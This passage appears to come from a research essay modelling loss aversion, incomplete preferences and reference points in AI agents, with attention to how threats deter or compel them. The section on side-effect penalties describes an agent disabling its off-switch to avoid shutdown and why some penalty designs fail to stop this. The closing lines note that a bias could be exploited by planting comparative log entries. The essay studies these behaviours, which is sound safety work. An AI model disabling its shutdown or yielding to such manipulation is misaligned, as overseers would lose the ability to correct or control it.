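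| Value to each person | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can stay stuck with mushroom even though two trades would have brought them pepperoni.

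Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract, signed before any offers arrive. With some probability John gives up the right to veto moves from mushroom to anchovy, and with another probability David gives up the right to veto moves from anchovy to pepperoni. The contract sets the two probabilities so that anchovy turns up as often as before. Suppose the contract turns 40 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and 40 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. David gains 80 from the first change and loses 40 from the second, while John loses 40 from the first and gains 80 from the second. Each is 40 better off, and the committee now has a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its ranking has an incentive to close them.

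They admit several weak points. The two people ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and the contract may fail if the two disagree about which offers are likely. A committee that also plans ahead while trading can get much of the benefit without a complete ranking. Suppose it has mushroom and expects that taking anchovy will bring an offer of pepperoni with probability q. If both members commit to accepting that offer, the move to anchovy is worth 3 − q to David, which is always more than the 1 he gets from mushroom. It is worth 1 + 2q to John, which is at least the 2 he gets from mushroom when q is at least one half. If the committee expects no offer of pepperoni, it still refuses anchovy, so mushroom and anchovy remain unranked.

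The argument for completing an agent's preferences is therefore strongest when the agent decides on each trade separately but its preferences were tuned beforehand for a long run of trades. Wentworth and Lorell point out that either a human designer or a training process could do this tuning. An agent that plans and keeps to its plans can have incomplete preferences without ending up worse off.

### A threat against an agent with two criteria

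The following result is derived from the inertia rule, not from an experiment. Suppose an agent holds a password worth 10 on one criterion, such as its user's privacy, and 4 on another, such as finishing its task. Somebody demands the password, and the expected punishment for refusing is 7 on both criteria.

| | First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Have the password and risk punishment | 10 − 7 = 3 | 4 − 7 = −3 |
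| Do without the password | 0 | 0 |

If the expected punishment is between 4 and 10, an agent that already has the password will keep it, because surrendering it is worse on the first criterion, but an agent that does not have it will not take it, because taking it is worse on the second. Compellence needs an expected punishment above 10, so that surrender is better on both criteria. Deterrence needs only more than 4, which makes taking the password worse on one of them.

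The calculation treats "keep the password and risk punishment" as the status quo because Masatlioglu and Ok require the status quo to be one of the available options. Once the agent has been threatened, it can no longer keep the password without risking punishment. If it still compared its options with its situation before the threat, it would find both of them worse, and the rule would not determine which to choose.

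The calculation also uses the expected punishment on each criterion, the usual way to handle risk with incomplete preferences. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that Independence, an axiom behind this method, conflicts with another plausible principle when enough options are unranked. An agent that handles risk differently could have different thresholds.

Doubt about the threat can have the same effect as disagreement about the value of the holding. In Bewley (2011), *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, the agent has one measure of payoff but several probability distributions, and it leaves the status quo only if the change raises its expected payoff under all of them. Suppose the password is simply worth 10, and the agent thinks the probability of punishment could reasonably be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The harm must exceed 12.5 to deter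 the agent from taking the password, since 80% of 12.5 is 10. It must exceed 33.3 to make the agent surrender the password, since 30% of 33.3 is 10. If the other party could convince the agent that the probability was exactly 80%, both thresholds would be 12.5, so vagueness about the punishment makes the agent much harder to compel but hardly any harder to deter.

### Telling it apart from loss aversion

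The agent with two criteria has almost the same thresholds as the loss-averse agent described at the start, so threats alone would barely distinguish them, and payments and bets would distinguish them better.

| | No reference point, x = 10 | Loss aversion, x = 10, λ = 2.25 | Two criteria, 10 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment that deters taking | 10 | 4.44 | 4 |
| Expected punishment that compels surrender | 10 | 10 | 10 |
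| Payment that obtains the holding | 10 | 22.5 | 10 |
| Win needed to accept an even chance of losing 10 | 10 | 22.5 | 10 |

The payment and the bet are in credit that counts equally on both criteria. The bet therefore involves effectively one criterion, so the agent can rank its options and behaves as if λ were 1. If an item were worth 10 on both criteria, this agent's deterrence threshold would rise to 10, whereas the loss-averse agent's would stay at 4.44.

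A bet can also distinguish Bewley's inertia from a simple preference for the status quo. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that a tendency to favour the status quo is enough to explain the refusal of risky bets, the endowment effect and status quo bias. If that tendency is a fixed preference, it should appear even when the options are judged by only one criterion.

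A small sweetener is less useful here than it was for detecting indifference, because both agents will often refuse it. Which criterion the sweetener improves matters more. Suppose the agent on server A, which scores 8 for speed and 3 for security, is offered a server that scores 7 and 6. A loss-averse agent that adds up its gains and losses switches, because it counts the lost speed as 2.25 and the extra security as 3. An agent following the inertia rule stays, and would stay even if the new server scored 60 for security. It would switch if the new server's speed were raised from 7 to 8.

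Unlike an agent that follows the inertia rule, a loss-averse agent can abandon something it would have chosen if it had started with nothing. Masatlioglu and Ok show this with a standard model in which each equal addition to a gain adds less utility than the one before. Starting with nothing, the agent prefers a mug and $100 to $103 alone, because the mug adds 1 to its utility, while another $3 on top of $100 adds only 0.95. Once it owns the mug and the $100, it measures gains and losses from those holdings. Losing the mug now lowers its utility by 2, but gaining $3 raises it by 2.41, so it gives up the mug and $100 for $103.

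### What is known about language models

Several results from earlier sections would make sense if language models followed the inertia rule. Reasoning models had a λ close to 1 in plain bets over money, while some models favoured the current split of a safety budget between two programmes that are hard to compare. But these results come mostly from different models, and inference or imitation could explain the budget choices just as well.

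Other evidence suggests that some models choose by one of several rankings at a time, rather than like a committee whose members have vetoes. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to compare jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ranking with random noise could not account for such cycles. Drawing one of several consistent rankings at random for each answer often predicted the choices better. In the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

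A random mixture would respond to threats differently from a committee. Suppose half of a model's answers came from a ranking in which the password was worth 10, and half from one in which it was worth 4. If the expected punishment were 7, the model would surrender the password half the time if it already had it, and would refrain from taking it half the time if it did not, so compellence and deterrence would work equally often. Someone who repeated the demand in three separate conversations would have a 7/8 chance of getting the password at least once, whereas a committee with vetoes would refuse every time.

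Models also seem poor at recognising gaps in preferences described to them. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models almost never said they could not decide between bundles that the stated preferences left unranked, though they correctly answered every comparable question that had a definite answer. The prompt supplied these preferences, so a model might still have gaps in its own. But an agent told to protect both privacy and progress on a task, without being told how to weigh them against each other, might well invent a weighting and then give up the password to make progress.

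Standard tests of rationality can miss such gaps. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tests how models choose investments and includes a "completeness index", but this index measures only the probability that the model names one of the options on the menu. A model that picked arbitrarily between two options it could not rank would get a perfect score. To find a gap, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choices change, then repeat the question with each option in turn as the model's current holding.

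## How training or design can give an agent a reference point

The inertia rule turns whatever an agent currently holds into a reference point. A designer can also write a reference point into the reward, and ordinary training can produce something similar by accident.

### Rewards that count losses more heavily

The most direct way to give an agent a reference point is to weight losses more heavily than gains in its reward. Suppose the reward is the change in the value of what the agent holds, and the designer multiplies every decrease by λ = 2.25. An agent that gives up something worth 10 and then gets it back scores −22.5 + 10 = −12.5, even though it ends up with what it had at the start.

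Such an agent avoids trades in which it has to give first. Suppose it can swap an item worth 10 for one worth 15. If the swap happens in one step, the change is +5 and the agent accepts. If it hands over its own item in one step and receives the other in the next, the loss counts as −22.5 and the gain as +15, for a total of −7.5, so it refuses. A programmer may choose the length of a step for convenience, but that choice can determine whether the agent shows an endowment effect.

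A demand for a loan would expose this bias more clearly than a demand for a gift. If the item is certain to be returned, an agent without the extra weight loses nothing by lending it (ignoring discounting), so it lends under any real threat. The loss-weighted agent counts the loan as −12.5 and the threat as −2.25 times the expected punishment, so it lends only when that punishment exceeds 5.6. With a gift, λ cancels as before and the threshold is 10 for both agents.

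*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) describes a trading agent trained on a reward of this kind, with λ set at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3. Returns did not consistently improve at 1.5 or 2 and got worse at 2.5 and 3. The paper suggests that the heavier penalty may have made the agent avoid trading, but does not report how often the agent traded.

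The experiment is a poor test of attachment because the agent's state recorded the price of the asset but not how much of it the agent held. The agent therefore could not act differently when it owned the asset. Selling at the market price also leaves the total value of cash and assets unchanged, so the reward counted falls in the price as losses but never counted a sale as one. The price followed a random walk with a typical daily move of 1, so the average weighted reward for holding one unit for a day is about 0.4 × (1 − λ), or −0.4 at λ = 2. The agent therefore does best by owning nothing, which is the reverse of an endowment effect.

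No strategy makes a profit on average when prices follow a random walk, so the poor returns at high λ may be partly chance. Agents that started with 5 or 10 units did much better than those that started with none, which He attributes to faster learning, though the asset they already held may simply have risen in price.

Some researchers use "loss aversion" when the reference point is what another agent earned. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, had pairs of agents play a repeated game with one large and one small reward per round. If both went for the same reward, neither got anything. The researchers reduced an agent's reward whenever it had earned less than the other agent over the last two rounds. With a penalty of half the shortfall, the agents learned to take turns at the large reward much sooner than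 they did with no penalty.

This penalty is closer to envy than to ordinary loss aversion, because the reference point is the other player's earnings. An agent trained with it would rather destroy an item than give it to a rival who was already ahead, while an agent that only weighed its own losses more heavily would be indifferent between the two.

A reference point can also move as offers arrive, which may make an agent give things up too easily. In *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents*, Kleinberg, Kleinberg and Oren (2020) analyse an agent that sees offers one at a time, can't return to an offer it has rejected, and must eventually accept one. Its reference point is the best offer so far, which the designer can store in the state. Suppose the agent weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the first offer is 0.45, and the second has a 1% chance of being 100 and is otherwise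 nothing. Waiting brings 1 on average, but the agent takes the 0.45 because the likely disappointment lowers the value it places on waiting by 0.56, to 0.44.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, across all such problems, an unbiased agent's average result can be better than a biased agent's by a factor of up to the loss weight (here 2.25). A seller with this bias who had to choose one of a series of buyers would accept low early offers, whereas the endowment effect predicts that owners hold out for higher ones.

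### Penalties for departing from earlier behaviour

Language-model training often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to take notes while they work through long texts, is a recent example. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For a single choice, training then tries to maximise:

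average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / starting probability)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. This requires r − β × ln(new probability / starting probability) to be the same for every action, where r is the action's reward. Rearranging gives the best policy:

new probability = starting probability × e^(r/β) / a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

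Suppose a model concedes to a certain demand 10% of the time before training, and conceding earns one unit more than refusing. Without a penalty, the best policy is to concede every time. With a penalty weight of β = 1, training multiplies the odds of conceding by e, from 1/9 to about 0.30, so the model concedes only 23% of the time. Conceding every time would earn more reward, but the penalty of ln(10), or about 2.3, would exceed the gain. With β = 0.1, the same model would concede more than 99.9% of the time.

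The penalty depends on the model's actions, not on who holds what, so the refusals it produces don't reflect attachment, though they might appear to if someone saw only the trained model. A large β makes an agent stubborn only where its earlier version was stubborn. If the model had started out conceding 90% of the time, the same penalty would have anchored it to conceding.

However, the penalty can preserve an endowment effect that the earlier version already had. Suppose a model keeps whichever item it holds 90% of the time, as Knetsch's students did with mugs and chocolate, and training then gives it one extra unit of reward for finishing with chocolate, with β = 1. After training, a model that starts with a mug will swap it 23% of the time, and one that starts with chocolate will keep it 96% of the time. The reward depends only on the final item, but the odds of finishing with chocolate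 are 81 times as high for a model that starts with chocolate as for one that starts with a mug, the same ratio as before training.

A starting policy that favours inaction would produce much the same thresholds as the fixed preference for the status quo in the earlier table. Suppose the model starts with a 10% chance of acting, whether the action is taking a thing worth 10 or handing it over. With β = 1, the trained model acts half the time when acting is worth ln(9), or about 2.2, more than not acting. At that point, the expected punishment is 7.8 for deterrence and 12.2 for compellence. Real training usually stops before it reaches the exact optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

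### Penalties for side effects

Some designs compare the state of the world with a baseline state on purpose. The aim is to stop an agent from causing damage that its reward doesn't mention, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as:

task reward − weight × deviation from the baseline state

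One possible baseline is the starting state of the world. Another, called inaction, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. A third, called stepwise inaction, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline may interfere with other people. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent takes the dish off the belt because eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly. The inaction baseline avoids this but can make an agent undo its own work. In another world, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. The stepwise baseline removes both incentives.

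The same logic determines how an agent would respond to a demand, though Krakovna and colleagues did not test this. The table is for an agent that needs a server for its work and is penalized for any increase or decrease in what it is able to do.

| Baseline | Hand over a server held from the start | Hand over a server acquired later | Take back a server that a thief took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Penalty at every later step | Ends a penalty | Ends a penalty |
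| Inaction | Penalty at every later step | Ends a penalty | Penalty at every later step |
| Stepwise inaction | One penalty | One penalty | One penalty |

The starting-state agent guards its original holdings and tries to recover them if they are lost, but gives up later acquisitions easily. The stepwise agent's reference point follows its current holdings, much as loss aversion is supposed to work in people. Once it has lost a server, it treats the loss as normal.

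Under the two inaction baselines, the penalty for handing over the server also depends on whether the other party is using coercion or brute force. If the other party can only punish a refusal, the agent would keep the server by doing nothing, so handing it over incurs a penalty. If the other party will seize the server anyway, doing nothing leads to the same loss, so handing it over incurs no penalty.

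How the agent measures deviation matters as much as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, which penalises only losses of ability. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency*. This method compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals after an action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing. It adds up the sizes of the differences, so it penalises gains of ability as well as losses.

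Suppose the server is worth 10 to the agent's task, and gaining or losing it would change the agent's abilities by an amount that carries a penalty of 5. If the punishment itself doesn't affect those abilities, the stepwise baseline gives these thresholds:

| Penalty | Deterrence needs an expected punishment above | Compellence needs an expected punishment above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
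| For losses of ability only | 10 | 15 |
| For gains and losses of ability | 5 | 15 |

Penalising an agent only for losses produces the pattern of an endowment effect. Penalising it for gains as well makes it behave as if it had a fixed preference for the status quo.

Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses for a safety reason. Suppose an agent will be shut off in a moment unless it disables its off-switch. Staying on lets it do more than it could if it did nothing, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch. The same design should weaken a threat to shut the agent down unless it surrenders a password. Doing nothing leads to shutdown, so surrendering the password to stay on counts as a large deviation from that baseline.

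This protection depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In one of their examples, an agent has two steps in which to disable its switch, and one of its other goals gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 for that goal, and waiting one step is worth 249 because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, so the penalty is tiny. The version of their agent that learned by trial and error failed the shutdown test for this reason. Comparing the two paths several steps ahead, with the agent doing nothing further on either, makes the penalty much larger.

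All of these results come from small grid worlds, where Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to make an agent cautious. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other ways of scoring an action, and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs to limit the rate of bad outcomes.

### Selection through bargaining

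An agent might also acquire an endowment effect because it helps in bargaining. *Learning to like what you have* (Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler, 2005) argues that this happened in human evolution. A trader who overvalues what they own is less worried about the talks failing, and can therefore get better terms.

The 2003 working-paper version by Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler sets out the model. Half of the traders own one unit of good x and half own one unit of good y. They meet in random pairs and barter. A trader's fitness F depends on how much of each good they end up with, and a mixture is better than a large amount of one good. But traders bargain according to a utility that can differ from fitness:

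utility of an x-owner = F + e × (amount of x the owner keeps)

A positive e is an endowment effect. The two traders agree on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of their utility gains over the disagreement point. A positive e raises an owner's utility at that point, so the partner has to offer more, but it also makes the owner keep too much of their own good.

Huck and colleagues prove that fitness rises with e when e is zero or negative, so a small positive e always does better than zero. They also prove that if fitter types become more common, traders with a negative e die out, a population with no endowment effect is unstable, and some traders with a positive e survive.

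A worked example shows both the benefit and the cost. Let fitness be √x + √y, so that a trader who fails to reach a deal has a fitness of 1. Solving the model for e = 0 and e = 0.2 gives:

| A trader's fitness | Partner has e = 0 | Partner has e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader has e = 0 | 1.414 | 1.359 |
| Trader has e = 0.2 | 1.461 | 1.401 |

The trader does better with the bias, whatever the partner is like. Against an unbiased partner, the biased trader keeps 60% of their own good and still gets 47% of the other. But two biased traders trade too little, so each gets a payoff of 1.401, compared with 1.414 for two unbiased traders.

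*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes why a small bias of this sort can survive in general. A player who departs slightly from maximising their own payoff loses almost nothing directly, and can gain from how the departure changes the other player's behaviour. But this gain arises only if the other player can tell, at least roughly, what the first player's preferences are. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) notes that which preferences survive depends decisively on how well players can observe each other's preferences. Huck and colleagues treat the Nash solution as a shortcut for a process in which traders come to act as if they knew each other's type.

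Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, only partly meets these conditions. The training reward can replace fitness, and a designer can assign the goods at random in each game. But most reinforcement learning selects actions directly, not a separate set of preferences. An agent could learn to demand a high price from partners who tend to give way, while still valuing the item at its true worth. It would then bargain hard when buying as well as when selling.

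Another difficulty is that the benefit of the bias depends on how the other side reacts. In a typical training step, the opponent's policy is fixed, so a new reluctance to sell increases reward only if that policy already responds to refusals with better offers. If training instead changed both copies together and rewarded their combined result, it would select against the bias, because each trader's fitness falls from 1.414 to 1.401 when both have it.

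Language models may also fail to respond to the disagreement point. In Shah and colleagues' house negotiations, GPT-4o-mini's median price was the same whether the seller's position was strong or weak. If better alternatives don't get an agent better terms, overvaluing what it holds can't do so in the way Huck and colleagues describe.

A closer match would be a population of agents with different built-in values of e that play many games and learn how each partner bargains. The designer would then copy the agents with the highest true reward. According to the model, a positive e would spread if partners were assigned at random. Letting the agents choose their partners might prevent this, because every trader in the example does better with an unbiased partner. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that partner choice can change which preferences survive, and that neither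 purely selfish preferences nor efficient ones always win.

The model includes barter but not threats, where visible preferences would also matter. Suppose an owner acts as if an item worth 10 were worth 15, and somebody can threaten an expected harm of 12. A threatener who knows that the owner will refuse has little reason to make the threat, so the bias saves the owner a loss of 10. If the threatener doesn't know this and makes the threat, the owner refuses and accepts an expected harm of 12 to keep something worth 10.

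### Preferring what did relatively well before

Language models can also pick up a reference point from a record of past results. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) had models choose between slot machines grouped into four fixed pairs. The average payoffs in each pair were $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After 20 rounds in which the prompt listed what both machines in a pair had paid, the models had to choose between machines from different pairs.

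The interesting choices are between the better machine from a low-paying pair and the worse machine from a higher-paying pair. The table shows how often each model chose the machine with the higher average payoff, over about 30 runs.

| Model and prompt | $21 over $18 | $27 over $18 | $33 over $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain record | 17% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, record compares the two payoffs | 3% | 31% | 63% |
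| GPT-4 Turbo, estimates winnings first | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B, plain record | 50% | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B, record compares the two payoffs | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B, estimates winnings first | 80% | 100% | 97% |

GPT-4 Turbo usually preferred the $18 machine to the $21 one, apparently because the $18 machine had paid more than the one it was previously paired with. Adding a phrase such as "4 dollars more than" to each line of the record made this bias much stronger in both models, while asking for an estimate of the winnings nearly eliminated it. The prompt did not mention the models' own earlier choices, so the bias cannot be a habit of repeating them.

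The same researchers extended the work to five tasks and four models in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025). Averaged over the models, the bias was significant in two tasks with a plain record and in four with explicit comparisons. They described the models' choices with a formula in which the value of a payoff is:

(1 − ω) × (its place in the range of all payoffs so far) + ω × (its place in the range of payoffs in that round)

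A machine's place in a range runs from 0 for the lowest payoff to 1 for the highest. Using the average payoffs, the $18 machine is at 1/7 of the overall range and the $21 machine is at 2/7, but the $18 machine is at the top of its own pair and the $21 machine is at the bottom of its pair. The $18 machine therefore looks better when ω, the weight on place within the pair, is above 0.125. The average ω was below this threshold with a plain record (0.109) and above it with comparisons (0.257).

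Gemma 7B, which had no training in chat or instruction-following, also showed the bias when the record included comparisons. In 91% of cases, it chose the option that had done relatively well, compared with 62.5% for an agent that maximised payoffs. Training on human text thus seems enough to produce the bias, and a penalty for leaving the starting policy could help preserve it through later training.

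All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not share the bias. It is also uncertain how much language models learn from rewards in a prompt. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models improved almost as much over repeated attempts at a task when the researchers reversed, randomised or removed the rewards as they did with the real rewards. The models in the slot-machine tasks could use the payoffs when asked to estimate their winnings, but other agents may make little use of the rewards in their logs.

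The reference point in these experiments is the payoff of a neighbouring option, and the models didn't own any of the machines. Still, an agent that logged its tools' performance might refuse to swap a server that had been the faster of one pair for a better server that had been the slower of another. Someone who wanted the agent's server could exploit the same bias by adding log entries that compared it with a faster one.
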